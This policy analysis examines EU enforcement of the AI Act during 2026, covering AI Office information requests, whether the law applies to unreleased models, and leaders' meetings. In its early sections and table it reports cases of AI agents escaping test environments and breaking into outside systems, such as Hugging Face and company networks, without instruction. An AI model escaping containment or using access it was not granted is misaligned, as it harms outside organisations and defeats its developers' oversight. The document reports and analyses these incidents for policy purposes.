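The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, pointed out that the office had few people to use these powers.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 recipients by Agence Europe's count. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative before August, but now it expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels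 for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The questions to the most advanced providers were mainly about security, independent testing and monitoring of models in use. Virkkunen had warned in August about models leaving their test environments. On 9 October she told the AI Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

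By then, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of several known incidents:

| Developer | What happened during testing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages |
| OpenAI, summer | An agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed in the summer | A model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations |
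| Google, disclosed in September | A Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the systems of three companies |

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the same day that requests had gone out but did not name the companies.

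These cases complicate the security argument. Advocates had warned ministries about criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and most of the response to Mythos concerned such attackers. In these incidents, nobody had instructed the models to attack the organisations they entered, so the risk was closer to what the code calls loss of control. Cyber agencies still have good reason to care about both dangers, because both can lead to intrusions. Patching or better passwords would help against both, but only the developer can keep a model inside its test environment.

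Regnier's tone was much firmer than the Commission's in the spring. On 11 September he said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insisted in October that the threat of large fines or bans made the law strong enough.

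By early December, the only known use of these powers was to request information, and no fine, restriction or recall had become public. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called such requests a necessary first step but insufficient on their own (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case that could survive in court, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of reluctance to impose them.

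The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report on the RubyGems incident that the AI Act required. The reporting duty already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet issue fines. A report in May might have prompted questions about OpenAI's test environments before its agent reached Hugging Face.

### Does the law apply before launch?

The incidents made a technical dispute about the AI Act matter in practice. In July Virkkunen had said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before companies place them on the EU market, but technology companies disputed whether the rules apply before that point.

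Virkkunen's statement is well founded for a model that a company is about to sell in Europe. Recital 114 of the Act calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and the code of practice requires a report to the AI Office by release day, or shortly afterwards in some cases. But the provider is responsible for this work. The law does not oblige a public body to test the model first, and the Commission wrote in its plan only that the Act "highlights the importance" of outside evaluation before deployment.

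It is much less clear what the AI Office can demand while a model is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. On that reading, a company that let a model escape during a test could already be in breach. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) likewise says the Commission can evaluate models before release.

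Lawyers who doubt this cite the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel described the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. In his view, using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions", and experts have not reached a consensus.

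The Act's text offers some support to both sides. A provider must notify the Commission soon after a model reaches the compute threshold, which can happen months before launch. This requirement would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models until their release. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's systems has plainly acted in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which does not describe a laboratory accident well.

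The answer determines how much warning governments can get. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, discovers in March that it can break into hospital networks, and starts selling it in Europe in June. If the Commission is right, the AI Office could ask for the test results in March, and hospitals might have three months to prepare. If the companies are right, the Office might have to wait until June. The hardest case for the Commission is a model that the company never offers in Europe, because restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to products on the EU market.

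Some of this may not need a court ruling. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments in the code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. He also wanted the Commission to clarify which measures it could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider fixes a safety problem. He warned that a provider could otherwise shut down that model and carry on with another.

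Brando Benifei's remarks about Mythos in May had concerned European capability. He now defended the law he had helped negotiate, telling Soares that the AI Office had the necessary powers but needed political backing, resources and technical expertise "to act immediately". Asked that month about calls to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Neither statement resolved the disagreement over unreleased models, and Benifei himself spoke of recalling models "placed on the EU market".

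### Evidence on cyber threats and capabilities

On 10 November, ENISA reported that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). ENISA rated the threat to the EU as "substantial". It also found that member states had improved their defences, averaging 71.53 out of 100 on its index of cybersecurity maturity, capabilities and resources.

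EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) notes that the report's threat findings cover activity observed in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the report is less informative about frontier models than its date suggests. The findings show that attackers were already using AI widely, which supports spending on defence, but they cannot show what criminals might do with a model as capable as Mythos 5.

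In its July plan, the European Commission had cited more direct evidence of capability from research by Britain's AI Security Institute. In controlled cybersecurity tests, the most advanced models could complete increasingly long tasks without human help. The estimated length of these tasks had been doubling on a timescale of months, and recent results suggested that the pace might be increasing.

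Controlled tests cannot show how a model would perform against a well-defended bank. This research also predates Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 in September, so it does not cover the newest models.

Even so, the trend weakens the argument that ministries can simply patch first. A fully updated system is still exposed to flaws that the software's maker does not know about, and AI is making such flaws quicker to find. Security then depends more on the AI provider's safeguards and on preventing theft of the model, both of which the systemic-risk rules cover.

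### What the Commission had delivered by December

Three of the plan's main measures were due by the end of December 2026, so they were not yet late at the start of that month. The European Commission's web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, updated on 24 November, still described the access blueprint and the testing platform as future work. No launch of the open-source pilot was publicly known. The evaluation capacity was not due until 2027, and the defence working group had no deadline.

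A few weeks' delay would matter little for the patching pilot, which can start with a handful of projects. The blueprint was more urgent because Anthropic had already released a newer version of Mythos than the one ENISA was testing, and European hospitals, banks and power companies that wanted access still had to persuade each American provider separately.

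## Heads of government: from the June conclusions to the Dublin meeting, June to December 2026

In June 2026 the EU's heads of government adopted 22 pages of conclusions that do not mention AI. In November they met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to the subject. There they mostly announced investment in European technology, and they expressed general support for supervising frontier models but announced no new measure to do so. The firmest statement on oversight had come in September, when leaders from eight member states signed an international call for mandatory testing before release.

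### The June and October conclusions

The European Council adopts its conclusions by consensus, so they are a better guide to what the 27 governments agree on than any one leader's speech. In its conclusions of 18 and 19 June, the European Council (2026) devoted seven paragraphs to defence and security. It condemned Russian violations of European airspace, called for faster work on drones, air defence, missiles and space, and said it wanted Europe to be ready to defend itself by 2030. It also condemned hybrid attacks, notably by Russia and Belarus, and called for urgent efforts to improve preparedness and protect critical infrastructure.

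The leaders met ten weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and six days after the US export order. They mentioned neither AI nor cyberattacks in their passage on hybrid attacks, though it would cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The only measure they welcomed there was an action plan on drones. Three weeks before the meeting, a Russian drone carrying explosives had crashed into a residential building in Romania.

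Their remarks on biological threats covered natural outbreaks but not pathogens that someone might make on purpose. They expressed concern about Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and drew lessons about coordination through the World Health Organization from a recent hantavirus crisis.

The agenda explains part of the omission. António Costa, the president of the European Council, named competitiveness, the EU's next long-term budget, Ukraine and the Middle East as topics in his invitation, *European Council of 18-19 June 2026* (Costa, 2026). But the leaders added short passages on other matters, including Armenia and the EU's islands, so a government that wanted a paragraph on AI could have asked for one. Friedrich Merz had chaired the meeting that approved Germany's AI security institute only ten days earlier.

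The leaders did address simplification in the conclusions, stressing the "urgency of decisive progress" on cutting administrative burdens, among other economic goals. They did not single out the AI Act, but a digital minister who wanted lighter rules could quote that sentence, and the conclusions contained nothing comparable for an interior minister defending the systemic-risk rules.

In October the leaders returned to competitiveness and defence, as planned. The European Council's (2026) summary of its conclusions of 15 and 16 October also lists Ukraine, Moldova, the budget, the Middle East, migration and enlargement. The summary's subject tags include online safety but not AI or cybersecurity. Tags are a rough guide, since leaders can discuss AI under competitiveness, but they suggest that AI was not yet a separate subject.

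### The September call for mandatory testing

Between those two meetings, some of the same leaders went much further. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen published a joint appeal, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wanted companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

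The signatories justified the appeal by citing AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. That description matches the laboratory incidents of 2026. The signatories did not mention criminals, terrorists or CBRN weapons, so their concern was closer to loss of control than to misuse.

The signatories from the EU were the leaders of Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Merz's signature is the most striking, because an earlier German government had tried to keep binding rules for AI models out of the AI Act and his own had pressed for more simplification that spring. Latvia's signatory was its president, who does not normally sit in the European Council.

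These eight countries have about 38% of the EU's population, enough to block an attempt to weaken the systemic-risk rules if their ministers voted in the spirit of the appeal their leaders signed. The ministers are not obliged to do so. The appeal does not mention the AI Act, and digital ministers would normally cast the votes.

It also asked little of EU governments, because the AI Act and the code of practice already cover much of what it asked of companies. A European leader who signed was mostly asking the rest of the world to adopt something similar. The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies and names no public authority to impose it. Still, a leader who thought the EU's rules were a mistake would have had little reason to recommend them to others.

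*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that France, the United States, China and Britain did not sign the statement. Italy and Poland are also missing from the original list, although the statement remained open to other leaders. Not signing is weak evidence of opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for example, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

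### The Dublin meeting of 13 November

Business leaders were pressing the European Council in the other direction. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) is an open letter to the 27 leaders from 59 figures in science, technology and business, published on 15 October, the day the October meeting opened. Its first priority is "Simplification over Suffocation". The other four are growing European technology companies, investment, institutions for talent and a strategy to compete. The signatories also warned that whatever the 2028–2034 EU budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035".

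On 3 November, Costa invited the leaders to Dublin to discuss AI (*Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), he wrote that the speed of development made it necessary for leaders to hold a first dedicated discussion. On X he listed the topics as competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and the EU's contribution to international governance. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ budú v Dubline rokovať o umelej inteligencii a jej vplyve* (2026) also lists *bezpečnosť*, which can mean either security or safety in Slovak.

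Costa's two guest speakers represented the two sides of the debate. Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral AI, was to speak about Europe's position in the world, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was to join the discussion of safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). A month earlier, Hinton had joined some 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for AI breaches to be made public, according to Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

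The agenda still favoured industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described it as "competitiveness first", with funding and red tape ahead of safeguards. Ukraine also took up some of the time, as US envoys had flown to Dublin to meet President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the leaders had to settle who would represent Europe in peace talks. Judging by the title of its article that morning, *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026), Euronews expected this dispute to overshadow AI.

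Informal meetings do not adopt European Council conclusions, so the outcome must be reconstructed from statements by Costa, von der Leyen and individual leaders. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the main announcements in *Roundup* (2026) and, in Chinese, in *欧盟领导人讨论人工智能与乌克兰和谈* (张 and 赵, 2026).

| Subject | What was announced | Money or date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI | About €30 billion |
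| Technological sovereignty | A financing proposal from the Commission | At least €500 billion needed, by von der Leyen's estimate |
| AI in industry | Plans for five sectors | First results promised within two weeks |
| European technology companies | A meeting in Paris hosted by Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten | Planned for 2 December |
| Supervision and international cooperation | Costa stressed their importance | Leaders to return to AI in February 2027 |
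| Effects on society | A central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit | No sum given |

Supervision received no sum, although the AI Office was by then investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a better sign of priorities than the size of the €30 billion. The €30 billion would cover 400 years of running costs for an AI security institute of the size Bitkom proposed for Germany, but this comparison exaggerates the difference in priorities because data centres cost far more than testers, whatever a government thinks of either.

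Much of the money was also uncertain. Stanciuc reported that the gigafactory plan dated from 2025, when the Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for it, and that it had stalled because governments disagreed about competitiveness spending in the next long-term budget. The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs from public and private sources. According to 张 and 赵, von der Leyen said that chips, computing power and frontier AI still lacked large-scale investment, and that the leaders had shown a shared will to finance technological sovereignty.

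Among the leaders whose remarks Xinhua reported, only Costa spoke about supervision. Macron called for more investment and faster decisions, and wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. No leader in these accounts mentioned the AI Act or its first investigations. Xinhua's report is short and leaves out a great deal, and Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) describes a discussion that covered responsible development as well as industry. But the leaders left Dublin without making a public commitment on dangerous models, whatever they may have said about them in private.

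### Two meanings of security in advice to the Commission

Two groups of advisers also told the Commission in 2026 that frontier AI mattered for Europe's security, but they focused on different problems and made different recommendations.

The AI Office convened the first group, the Expert Forum on Frontier AI. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* set its first meeting for 23 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and asked for ideas on "competitiveness, sovereignty and security". More than 100 experts from AI companies, investors, universities and think tanks contributed, and representatives of member states also attended. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so outsiders cannot tell whether any ministry argued for model oversight.

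The AI Office published the experts' findings on 15 July. Its summary, the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), treats security as being able to rely on the technology. The experts wanted Europe to be able to "access, select, control, and benefit from" frontier models, most of which come from companies outside Europe. They considered weaker models an imperfect substitute. They thought the next one to two years could be decisive, and that the most urgent needs were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it.

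The summary does not mention attackers, cyber or CBRN tests, or stricter duties for providers. However, the experts counted Europe's "regulatory strength", along with its market size and industrial base, among the assets that could give it leverage over those who control frontier models. They also wanted more legal certainty about the use of copyrighted and personal data for training. The AI Office stressed that the report is not the Commission's official position.

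The AI Office's running of this exercise matters because the office can seek fines and recalls but is also responsible for helping Europe build its own frontier models. Officials who want developers to invest in Europe have a reason to avoid frightening them. However, regular contact with developers could teach the office what a realistic test involves, which a regulator with few staff badly needs.

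The second group, made up of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, gave the Commission almost the opposite emphasis in a joint statement on 16 November, three days after the Dublin meeting. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they treat safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. They count dependence on foreign suppliers as a security issue, but they start with the technology itself, which they see as increasingly autonomous and embedded in critical infrastructure and crisis management.

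They therefore asked for effective enforcement of the AI Act and warned against compromising existing laws under outside pressure. In their view, lower-risk uses of AI could advance quickly, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones needed stronger testing and human oversight. They also recommended learning from near misses. The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, so the AI Office might never learn of a model that almost escaped its test environment.

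The advisers also wanted technological sovereignty, but they linked it to supervision, recommending that Europe become able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them. Under this definition, Europe would be more sovereign if its own experts could test the best models, even if it still bought them from American companies. The Commission's July action plan had proposed a European evaluation capacity for similar reasons, but without a budget. The statement came too late to influence the leaders in Dublin, though it could help Costa prepare the February discussion.

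### From rival arguments to a case for European models

By November, leaders no longer treated security and competitiveness simply as rival aims. Von der Leyen and Jetten had both signed the call for mandatory testing. Two months later, von der Leyen was asking for €500 billion and Jetten was preparing to host technology companies with Macron. Leaders could support both positions because the US order in June had made foreign control of frontier models a security problem, and European industry offered a solution that appealed to both camps.

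Think tanks were combining goals in a similar way. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) examined which policies would help Europe in five scenarios for advanced AI. Its *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* groups the resulting twenty options under building competitiveness, defending digital sovereignty and leading global governance. Here "defending" refers to Europe's independence, so a minister could endorse that goal without accepting that frontier models need stricter oversight because of attackers.

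The two arguments overlap much more on spending than on rules. A European model would satisfy both, but its developer would also take on the systemic-risk duties. The October letter puts simplification ahead of investment, so some of the most enthusiastic supporters of European AI could come to oppose those duties once they applied to a European company at the frontier. Until then, most of the compliance cost falls on American providers, so European leaders can support oversight and industry without choosing between them.

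If the Commission can offer a provider lighter enforcement in return for access to its best model, governments have a reason to keep the systemic-risk rules in law but also a reason not to enforce them fully. Access would help a hospital's defenders find flaws that attackers could exploit, but weaker enforcement could leave the model's safeguards or its protection against theft unchecked. The signatories of the September call asked for testing that companies could not avoid, which is hard to reconcile with relaxing enforcement in exchange for access.
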